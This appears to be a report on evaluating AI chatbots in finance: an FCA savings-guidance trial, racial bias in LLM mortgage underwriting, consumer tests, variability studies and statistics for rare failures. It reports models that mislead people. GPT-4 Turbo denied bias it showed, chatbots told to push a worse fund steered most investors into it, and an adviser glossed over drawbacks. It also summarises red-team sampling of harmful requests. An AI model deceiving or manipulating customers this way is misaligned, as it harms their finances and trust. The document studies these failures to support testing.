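When instructed to write for an 8-year-old, the models began to write about money trees, piggy banks and lemonade stands. One answer explained compound interest as replanting money fruit, and another implied that the money on a debit card was magic. Neither formula could detect this side effect. A short sentence about magic scores well on readability because it contains no difficult words, and similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether they are true. Staff noticed some of these problems and marked down several easy definitions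 for childish or unrealistic examples.

The FCA tried asking for an 8-year-old's reading level, or just a simple reading level, but the childish imagery tended to remain. The reading-level instruction was in the system prompt for all three prompts, so comparing them couldn't measure its effect. The few-shot prompt probably added to this imagery, since more than half of its worked examples mention toys, piggy banks, pocket money or ice cream.

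A bank could use a pilot like this to learn which model writes more simply and to list bad definitions to fix before launch. The pilot wouldn't measure whether customers understand the good definitions.

### Paired applications in lending

Unlike the definitions pilot, a test for discrimination in lending doesn't need experts to judge the answers, because the tester doesn't have to know whether an application deserves approval. The tester sends the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race or name, and counts how often the decision changes. Since race should make no difference, a consistent change in one direction is a fault.

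*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used real US mortgage applications and added an invented race and credit score to each. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval less often for Black applicants, by 8.5 percentage points among those with average credit scores and 13.3 points among those with low scores. It also recommended interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria.

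They also converted the approval gap into credit scores. In 2024 they calculated that a Black applicant would need a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, a revision of the same paper, put the figure at about 52, although the approval gap was still 8.5 percentage points. The conversion depends on how much each extra point of credit score raises the approval rate. The 2024 figure implies 0.07 percentage points, and the 2025 figure implies 0.16. The approval gap is therefore safer to quote than either credit score figure.

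A lender would normally keep race out of the prompt, so the revision included tests that signalled race through the applicant's name or city. These tests again showed disparities. The name test isolates race better, since a city also carries information about the local property market. Results were similar across the revision's eight models, which came from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood in 8,373 mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each application with a copy that instead had the figures for a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. The prompt included the percentage of local residents who belonged to minorities, but not the applicant's race.

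Three of the four small open models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1 8B and Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Area income differed slightly within each pair, but that could hardly explain a 20-point gap. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application.

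Bowen and colleagues had found that telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues tried longer instructions, with much less success. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
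|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

These models were much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers sent the prompts in a format that didn't match the models' training, which may have weakened the instructions. A bank can't assume that either result applies to its own system, so it has to rerun the pairs after adding the instruction.

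The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons, so it would have passed a test that looked only at decisions. Among applications from a Hispanic area in New York that it denied in both versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. Llama-Open-Finance-8B sometimes cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompts contained no credit history.

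As with rewordings, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average gap. A bank should therefore also count the pairs in which the decision changed, and run a sample of unaltered applications twice to see how many decisions differ by chance.

Paired tests work for advice too, but they detect only some of the differences in the advice people receive. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 US adults wrote their own requests for advice. Where a request didn't reveal the writer's gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" before sending it to GPT-5.2. The female label lowered the recommended share of savings in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. Requests written by women lowered it by another 0.96 points, whichever label they carried. A bank that swapped only the labels would find the first effect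 but miss the second, which comes from differences in what men and women choose to write.

### Questions with a mistake in them

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, and its experts marked the 228 answers. Each subject included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes the money question, which was "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" Savers could pay only £20,000 a year into ISAs. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

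The overall scores in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* were a poor guide to which tools would catch the mistake. Meta AI caught it despite having the lowest score, 55%, while Copilot missed it and scored 68%, close to Perplexity's top score of 71%.

Adding a false premise to a prompt changes its meaning, because the right response is then to correct the customer rather than give advice. A bank could still build a good test by asking where to put £20,000, the annual ISA allowance, and where to put £25,000, with several wordings of each ("got 25 grand to put in my ISA this year, where should it go?"). The test needs the £20,000 version because a chatbot that disputes every figure would pass the £25,000 one. The bank would also have to update the answers whenever the allowance changed.

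Which? ran another test in 2026 with five tools and 15 questions, all about money. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% to 67%, and Perplexity, the winner in 2025, tied for last place overall. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own test with search switched on. Google's objection is fair for the ranking, since a few questions could reorder tools that are only a few points apart. But one example is enough to show that an error can happen, and in this test ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist.

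One of the 15 questions asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, without giving any details. If a chatbot asked for them, the testers replied that the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had £10,000 for a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both the salary and the deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only for the salary. Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for medical triage. A bank could run one in an afternoon for the case of the saver who doesn't mention her £200 a month.

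### Running the same prompt again

Which? marked only one answer from each tool to each question in its 2025 test, so ChatGPT might have caught the ISA mistake on a second try. Several studies have measured how much financial answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of real US households and asked what percentage of their financial assets should be in stocks. When the researchers sent the same 200 profiles twice, the two answers differed by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Choukhmane and colleagues found more variation when they sent each person's request to GPT-5.2 five times. The recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, which means two runs would typically differ by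 about 7 points.

The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. Bakshi and colleagues supplied a complete profile and asked for one number. Choukhmane and colleagues used what people had written, let the model answer in prose, and had a second model turn the prose into figures. The conversion added little variation, with a median standard deviation of 1.6 points when they repeated only that step. A bank that tests its chatbot with complete profiles could therefore underestimate how much its advice will vary for customers.

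Both figures are small compared with the effect of changing the client's answer about risk. The profiles included the household's reply to a question about its willingness to take financial risks. In the survey that supplied the profiles, 41% of people chose a different reply two years later. When Bakshi and colleagues replaced the first reply with the second and changed nothing else, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points for those people. Some of them had surely changed their minds, in which case the advice should change, but others may have ticked a neighbouring box without becoming more or less willing to take risks.

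Rewording the whole prompt or setting the temperature to 0 hardly changed how much the recommendations swung with the client's reply, though the recommendations themselves may have differed between wordings. Warning the models that such replies are unreliable made most models steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, a client gave a reply one level away from an earlier one and then said it was a mistake. One question cut the unwanted change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. Real clients may answer less clearly than the scripted one.

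Variation matters more when the output is yes or no. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analysed simulated market data three times and decided each time whether returns were predictable. On 20 samples with no real pattern, the leading models gave the same answer in all three runs 70% to 85% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-32B did so 45% of the time, and only 15% of the time when the data contained a weak pattern, which is below the 25% expected from coin tosses.

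A benchmark score can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out. *QuantEval* (2026), a set of quantitative finance tasks, reports that three commercial models' scores on its knowledge and reasoning questions had standard deviations below half a percentage point across three runs. A bank comparing models needs the total score, but a customer who asks a question twice could still get different answers.

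Some banking tasks, such as matching payments to records, need exactly the same output every time. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on such tasks. At temperature 0, the number of requests running at once didn't affect how consistent the output was, so a bank could process large batches. But one model was consistent only 12.5% of the time across all tasks and temperatures, so a bank would need to test its own model's consistency before relying on temperature 0.

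## The savings account trial and live financial advice

The savings experiment measured people's decisions, whereas the definitions pilot relied on staff ratings. The FCA gave 9,305 UK adults guidance in one of three forms and asked them to choose an account for the saver described at the start of this report. Of those who had only a chatbot, 37% chose the right account, compared with 49% of those who had an ordinary web page.

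That chatbot followed a script. In later trials with live models, chatbots greatly improved or greatly worsened people's financial choices, depending on the instructions the chatbots were given.

### What participants saw

Each arm received its guidance differently:

- **Page only:** human-written questions and answers modelled on guidance websites such as MoneyHelper, with headings that opened to show the text.
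- **Page and chatbot:** the same page, plus a button that opened a chatbot called MoneyChatter and offered three ready-made follow-up questions.
- **Chatbot only:** the button and the three questions. Anyone who didn't click the button saw no guidance.

Participants then chose an account and answered five questions about what they had read. They completed a second task, on compound interest, with three more questions, and finished with a survey of attitudes.

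FCA staff adjusted the prompts for the chatbot's text, checked the model's replies and picked the best ones, so participants saw only screened replies. The prompt for the opening text included a message written as if from a customer with an income of £40,000 who could save an extra £200 a month for at least a year. The message left out her emergency savings, her wish for the best rate and her reluctance to invest. The model was therefore not answering quite the same question as the participants, though its text may still have been adequate because other instructions specified which products to cover.

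### How many people the trial needed

Two arms will differ a little by chance even when the guidance makes no difference. Researchers therefore decide in advance how small a real difference they want to detect, and work out how many people that takes. The FCA settled on 3.8 percentage points, after consulting policy staff and academics about what would be meaningful and considering its budget. The calculation goes like this:

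1. Assume that about half of each arm will choose correctly. This is the cautious assumption, because chance has the most effect at 50%.
2. With n people in each arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 3,300 people per arm, that is 1.23 points.
3. Call a difference statistically significant only if it exceeds 2.24 standard errors, or 2.76 points. The usual threshold is 1.96, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The FCA planned two main comparisons, so it allowed 2.5% for each.
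4. Add 0.84 standard errors, or 1.03 points, so that a real difference of this size will pass the threshold 80% of the time.

The detectable difference totals 3.8 points. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. The FCA recruited slightly fewer than the 9,900 people it had planned, which raised the detectable difference to about 3.9 points.

### What the chatbot changed

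| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct answers about the accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Correct answers about compound interest | 87% | 88% | 86% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |

The 12-point gap between the page and the chatbot alone is nearly ten standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The 1-point gap between the page and the combination could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for that gap runs from a loss of three or four points to a gain of one or two, so adding the chatbot to the page is unlikely to help much.

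Participants' understanding of the accounts suffered much less than their choice of account. Those in the chatbot-only arm scored lower by a statistically significant margin on only two of the five questions about accounts. One asked which account was most likely to earn the highest interest rate (3 points lower). The other was about the personal savings allowance, the amount of interest people can earn tax-free (6 points lower). The FCA suspects that participants failed to recognise the allowance because the chatbot had written its name without capitals or its usual abbreviation.

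Even with the page, only 49% of people chose the regular saver, although 92% could tell it from an easy access account. Knowing what each account does is evidently easier than matching one to a person's circumstances. A bank that tested only its customers' understanding would have found a loss of 2 points and missed most of the problem.

### Why people who ignored the chatbot still count

About a quarter of the chatbot-only arm never opened the chatbot, and half of those people spent no more than nine seconds on the page. The FCA still included them because it used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they do there.

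Dropping everyone who ignored the chatbot would make the comparison between the arms unfair. It would remove many of the least interested people from the chatbot arm, while equally uninterested people would stay in the page arm and lower its score. Including people who ignored the chatbot also matters in practice, because a bank that replaces its guidance page with a chatbot needs to know what will happen to all its customers, including those who never click on it.

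The same principle applies to people who drop out. In this trial 128 people did, and the FCA counted their missing answers as wrong. Only 52 of them were in the chatbot-only arm, which was 1.7% of that arm. Even if all 52 had chosen correctly, the gap would have shrunk by less than two percentage points.

People who saw no guidance could still explain a good part of the gap. If they guessed among the four accounts, they were right 25% of the time. If they would have scored 49% with the page, they lost 24 points on average, which lowers the whole arm's average by about 6 points. The other 6 points would then have to come from people who opened the chatbot, who would have scored about 41%. The people who saw no guidance probably account for less than 6 points, because someone who ignores a chatbot may not read a web page carefully either.

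### What engaged users can show

People who opened the chatbot did better than those who didn't, but this could happen even if the chatbot were useless, because people who know more about savings may be more likely to open it. For example, in an arm of 1,000 people, half might know a lot about savings and choose correctly 70% of the time, while the other half choose correctly 30% of the time. If the chatbot changes nobody's choice, but 80% of the knowledgeable half and 40% of the others open it, the 600 people who open it will choose correctly about 57% of the time, and the 400 who don't will do so 40% of the time.

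The FCA also looked at "highly engaged" participants, a label that required clicking only one follow-up question. Those in the chatbot-only arm scored 40%, which was significantly lower than the score of highly engaged participants who also had the page, and below the 49% average for everyone with the page alone. The FCA concludes that low engagement can't fully explain the result. That is probably right, and the rough calculation above supports it, but neither of these comparisons is randomized. People who click on a chatbot after reading a page of guidance differ from people who have nothing else to read. The direction of the bias is also unclear. The 40% overstates how well ordinary users did with the chatbot if keener people asked the follow-up questions, but understates it if people asked them because the opening message had confused them.

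There is a sounder way to estimate the effect on users, which is to start from the effect of offering the tool. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, ran a field experiment with a chatbot that helped households appeal against their property tax. Of the households with access, 78% started a conversation. Access raised the share that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. If the offer did nothing for the 22% who ignored it, the effect on those who used it was 9.1 ÷ 0.78, or about 12 points. (Filing an appeal isn't the same as winning one, and the increase was smaller among less-advantaged households.)

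In the FCA's page-and-chatbot arm, the same division gives a loss of about 2 points among chatbot users, which is still indistinguishable from zero. The division doesn't work for the chatbot-only arm, because people there who ignored the chatbot didn't have the page either.

### What the script and the layout leave open

The page and the chatbot differed in who wrote the text, how much of it people saw and how it looked on the screen. The FCA therefore can't say whether the wording or the presentation caused the chatbot's worse results, though it suspects that the chatbot's larger blocks of text contributed. Two more arms would have separated the causes, one with the human-written text in the chatbot window and one with the model's text on the page. If the page had worked equally well with either text, the layout would have been the cause.

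The trial also had no arm without guidance. The chatbot did worse than the page, but it may still have been better than nothing.

Participants couldn't type their own questions, which the FCA thinks may have discouraged them from using the chatbot. A live chatbot could have asked how the saver planned to pay in her money, or compared two accounts for someone who was stuck between them. It could also have made something up, as ChatGPT did when it recommended to Which? a savings product that didn't exist. The 12-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of a live chatbot's effect, which could be better or worse. The trial also covered only one saver, and it excluded phones and tablets for technical reasons, although many bank customers would use a chatbot on their phones.

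### Live advisers for investors

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) let people talk freely to a live model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. They recruited 64 people at one university who were interested in investing, and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story. The model asked questions to find out what the investor wanted, then discussed four companies one at a time. Afterwards the participant ranked the four companies, and the researchers compared the ranking with a financial expert's.

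Each story contained three investment preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends, but didn't list them. The table shows how many the adviser identified. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Investor in the story | Human expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Wants a steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks on undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
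| Average | 85% | 70% |

The expert spoke to only three people for each story, so the 85% is 23 preferences out of 27. The model's failure with the risk-taker is still too large to dismiss. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares or contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes recorded a preference that the participant hadn't expressed. Unlike the saver who knows about her monthly payments but forgets to mention them, these participants didn't know the right words for what they wanted, so a good adviser would have had to notice the confusion and ask again.

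When the model began the discussions without the investor's preferences, participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert's. With the preferences, the correlation was 0.31 overall, 0.48 when the model had identified more than half of them correctly, and −0.23 when it hadn't. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong shares. That may be true, but they divided participants by something that happened during the experiment, as the FCA did with its engaged users. Someone who misread the story would probably describe the investor badly and also rank the shares badly, whatever the adviser said.

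The study is best known for comparing two personalised advisers, one instructed to be extroverted and the other conscientious. The 31 participants in this part were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 out of 7 against 4.89, a statistically significant difference). But their rankings were closer to the expert's after they talked to the conscientious adviser (a correlation of 0.26 against 0.12). The researchers conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse guidance.

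The evidence for the preference is reasonable, although overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. The evidence that the guidance was worse is weak, because the difference between the two advisers' average correlations was 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.15. That standard error is based on about 30 rankings for each adviser and a standard deviation of 0.58, which is what random rankings of four shares produce. The researchers had calculated that they needed 29 participants to detect an effect on people's ratings of the adviser. Detecting this difference would take roughly 270 rankings for each adviser, using the FCA's method of calculation and the usual 5% threshold.

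There is some other reason to distrust the extroverted adviser. It used more positive words, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found it tended to pass over serious drawbacks of the shares.

### Trials with newer models

No published trial appears to have repeated the FCA's comparison using a live chatbot instead of the script. The closest is a preregistered experiment from April and May 2026, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). It used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and a choice with a right answer.

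Participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For someone investing 50 units, A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 before any growth, and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Because both funds track the same index, its performance doesn't affect which one is better. Fund A is better for investments below about 67 units, and Fund B is better for larger ones.

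The researchers told each adviser to promote a randomly chosen fund. The table shows how often investors chose the better fund. Without an adviser, 64% did.

| Adviser | Told to promote the better fund | Told to promote the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini, presented as the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80% | 49% |
| A professional financial adviser, paid to persuade | 82% | 38% |

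The difference between the two columns is the strongest evidence because the fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. Comparisons with the 64% are a little less reliable because the researchers ran the conditions on different days and the groups differed in some characteristics, but adjusting for those characteristics changed the results very little.

Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice made no detectable difference. Being good at the task also offered little protection. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because they followed the familiar rule of picking the lower management fee. Only 48% of such investors chose correctly when the chatbot promoted fund A.

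None of the investors used a chatbot instructed simply to find the better fund. When Greubel and colleagues tested the model alone with that instruction, it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 cases. Even when the chatbot promoted the better fund, 13% of investors chose the other one. This gap between model and user is much smaller than in the Oxford trial, probably because people find it easier to follow one clear recommendation than to choose among several possible illnesses.

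So a bank that trials a live chatbot is testing the model with a particular system prompt. If the sales department later adds an instruction to favour the bank's own fund, the earlier result no longer applies. A prompt sensitivity test wouldn't reveal the danger either, because such an instruction changes the task.

A chatbot can do harm even when its instructions are neutral. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a financial misconception they held, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts the market. When GPT-4o was told to correct the belief, agreement with it fell 49 points more than in a comparison group, on a scale from −100 to 100. When GPT-4o was told only to discuss the belief, 27.6% of participants came away believing it more strongly, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. The corrective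 conversations had several turns and the neutral ones apparently did not, so length may explain part of the difference in results.

These experiments also lacked an intention-to-treat analysis. Ross and colleagues excluded some people after assigning them to an arm. One reason was sending too few relevant messages, and they applied this rule only to the arm with the corrective chatbot. They kept 76% of that arm and at least 95% of the others. If the excluded people had changed their minds no more than the comparison group did, the effect would fall from 49 points to about 37, which is still large.

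Ross and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot matched its explanations to their financial knowledge moved 54 points away from the misconception, while those who got simpler explanations moved only 26. This finding is more fragile, because they kept only 44% of the matched group and 80% of the other. If nobody they excluded had changed their mind, the averages would be about 24 and 21 points, and the advantage would nearly disappear. That assumption is extreme, but a reader can't rule out something close to it from the published figures. It is therefore uncertain whether simpler explanations account for the FCA's result, which came from a model asked to write at an 8-year-old's reading level.

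People also follow advice only partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, then showed them one of two recommended portfolios, one much riskier than the other. Two OpenAI models had produced the portfolios in 2024 from the same information. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the study found no detectable difference in their return relative to that risk. This matters for studies like that of Choukhmane and colleagues, who simulated what would happen to households that acted on GPT-5.2's advice, because real households might move only a third of the way towards it.

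### Whether satisfaction can serve as a warning

Banks routinely ask customers to rate a chatbot, and ratings are much cheaper than a trial. In the FCA's experiment, ratings would have been misleading, because people in the chatbot arms were keener to use a chatbot in future. The FCA considered whether the compound interest task, which most people found easy, had put them in a good mood just before the survey. The difference in keenness remained large after the FCA adjusted for scores on that task.

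Such answers may be reasonable. The FCA's earlier research on automated debt advice found that people would pay more for the advice than it saved them, perhaps because they were glad not to have to decide for themselves. A bank may reasonably care how much customers value advice, as long as it doesn't treat this as evidence that they make better decisions.

In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors rated the chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The researchers suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a firm to check its chatbot's advice. I doubt this would catch much bad advice, because the rating fell by only a third of a point while the share of investors who chose correctly fell from 87% to 34%. A firm that saw only the 3.75 would probably think its customers were fairly happy.

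People can also like advice that has no effect on their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave.

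## What a clean test says about rare failures

Suppose a bank tests its savings chatbot before launch, marks 960 responses (as many as in the ChatGPT Health triage test) and finds no failures. The chatbot could still fail in about 310 of 100,000 conversations if the 960 responses are independent, and in about 2,700 if they come from 60 cases in 16 wordings each.

### The rule of three

If a chatbot fails with probability p each time and its responses are independent, the chance of n responses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 960 responses would all pass 38% of the time, so a clean result would be unremarkable. At 1%, they would all pass less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

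(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 960 responses, the limit is 3/960, or about 0.31%. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 clean responses.

The failure rate may be far lower than the limit, so the limit should not be read as an estimate. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are. The limit can also be too low if the marking misses failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, and a bank should ask the same about its marking. If its judge model catches only 80% of wrong recommendations, the limit rises from 0.31% to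 0.39%.

Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 520 independent prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the better model, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. At those lower rates, a single failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result.

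### What clustering does to the limit

Responses to the same case tend to pass or fail together, so the sixteenth wording of a case adds less information than a new case would. The within-case correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if responses to the same case are no more alike than responses to different cases, and 1 if they always get the same mark. Dividing the number of responses by the standard variance correction, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to human ratings, gives the number of independent responses that they are worth:

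effective sample size = (cases × wordings) / (1 + (wordings − 1) × ρ)

With 60 cases, 16 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 960 / 8.5, or about 113. The upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/113, or about 2.7%. It would be 0.8% with a correlation of 0.1, and 5% with a correlation of 1, because the 960 prompts would then amount to only 60 independent tests.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for difficult cases. The failures on the four emergency vignettes in the triage test imply a correlation of about 0.6, though four cases give only a rough estimate. Miller gives a larger example from MGSM, a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. Accounting for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.3.

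The bank can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every mark is the same. The usual standard error formula fails too. It gives zero for no failures in 960, which would wrongly imply that the chatbot never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters was reliable at every sample size. The bank therefore has to use a correlation from an earlier test that produced failures, or report the limit for several assumed correlations.

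The 2.7% is also approximate, because the formula describes the error in an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. A common model in which each case has its own failure rate (the beta-binomial) gives about 1.5% for the same correlation. Both figures are several times the 0.31% that the bank would get by ignoring the clusters.

### When to add cases and when to add wordings

The table shows what the bank could do next if the correlation is 0.5 and every response passes.

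| Cases | Wordings of each | Responses | Effective sample size | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 960 | 113 | 2.7% |
| 60 | 32 | 1,920 | 116 | 2.6% |
| 120 | 16 | 1,920 | 226 | 1.3% |
| 480 | 2 | 960 | 640 | 0.5% |
| 960 | 1 | 960 | 960 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of wordings per case barely lowers the limit on the overall failure rate. However many wordings a case has, it can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses. Here 1/ρ is two, so 60 cases can't provide more information than 120 independent responses. Adding cases to the bank is a better way to lower the limit.

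More wordings make sense when the correlation is low or new cases are expensive, for instance because several advisers have to agree on each answer. For a fixed budget, the best number of wordings per case is

√((cost of a case / cost of a wording) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If preparing a case costs nine times as much as running one more wording of it, the bank should use three wordings per case when the correlation is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.1. It also needs several wordings of each case to learn whether wording causes failures.

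### Whether the test prompts resemble real ones

Both limits assume that the test prompts, or the cases if the prompts are clustered, are a random sample of what customers will send. Test writers rarely sample at random. Suppose 2% of customers want to invest an inheritance, no test case mentions one, and the chatbot gives half of these customers the wrong advice. The overall failure rate is then at least 1%, three times the 0.31% limit. A larger test written in the same way would also miss the problem.

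Simulated conversations can differ greatly from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares the two for an agent that helps customers manage their bank cards. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations, but simulated users did so in only 22.4%. The simulation still identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often the agent fails in real use.

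Even a perfect random sample goes out of date. If the bank opens its chatbot to students, they may leave out different facts than existing customers do. If it adds mortgages, people will ask questions the test didn't include. If it changes the model, the 960 clean responses came from a system customers no longer use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that the estimated probability of extreme behaviour, such as endlessly long answers, varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as the model. They warn against treating their probabilities as rates in real use.

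### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Marking each response as a pass or a failure hides near misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it had 10,000 tries at each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Ordinary rewording could also raise the probability of a harmful answer, in one case from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

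Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. The team, mostly from Anthropic, starts with a small sample of prompts and estimates how risky the worst prompt would be among many more:

1. For each prompt in the sample, measure the probability p that the model gives the unwanted answer.
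2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to get the score of the worst prompt among n.
5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

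Suppose that a bank tests 1,000 savings questions. The worst has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the wrong account, and the tenth worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the prompt is ten times rarer. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter at each further step. (A real forecast would fit all ten scores, not two.)

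| How rare the prompt is | Exponent | Probability of the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Worst in 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| Worst in 10,000 | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| Worst in 100,000 | −1.69 | about 1 in 50 (forecast) |

Even if the bank has seen no wrong answers, it would still expect some customer's question to get one about 2% of the time. Small risks add up over many customers. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets a wrong answer.

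Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that are now old. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the team forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates, which give a developer false confidence, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

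The forecasts' average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, so those outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. The errors were much lower in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku's actual answers, but those forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts.

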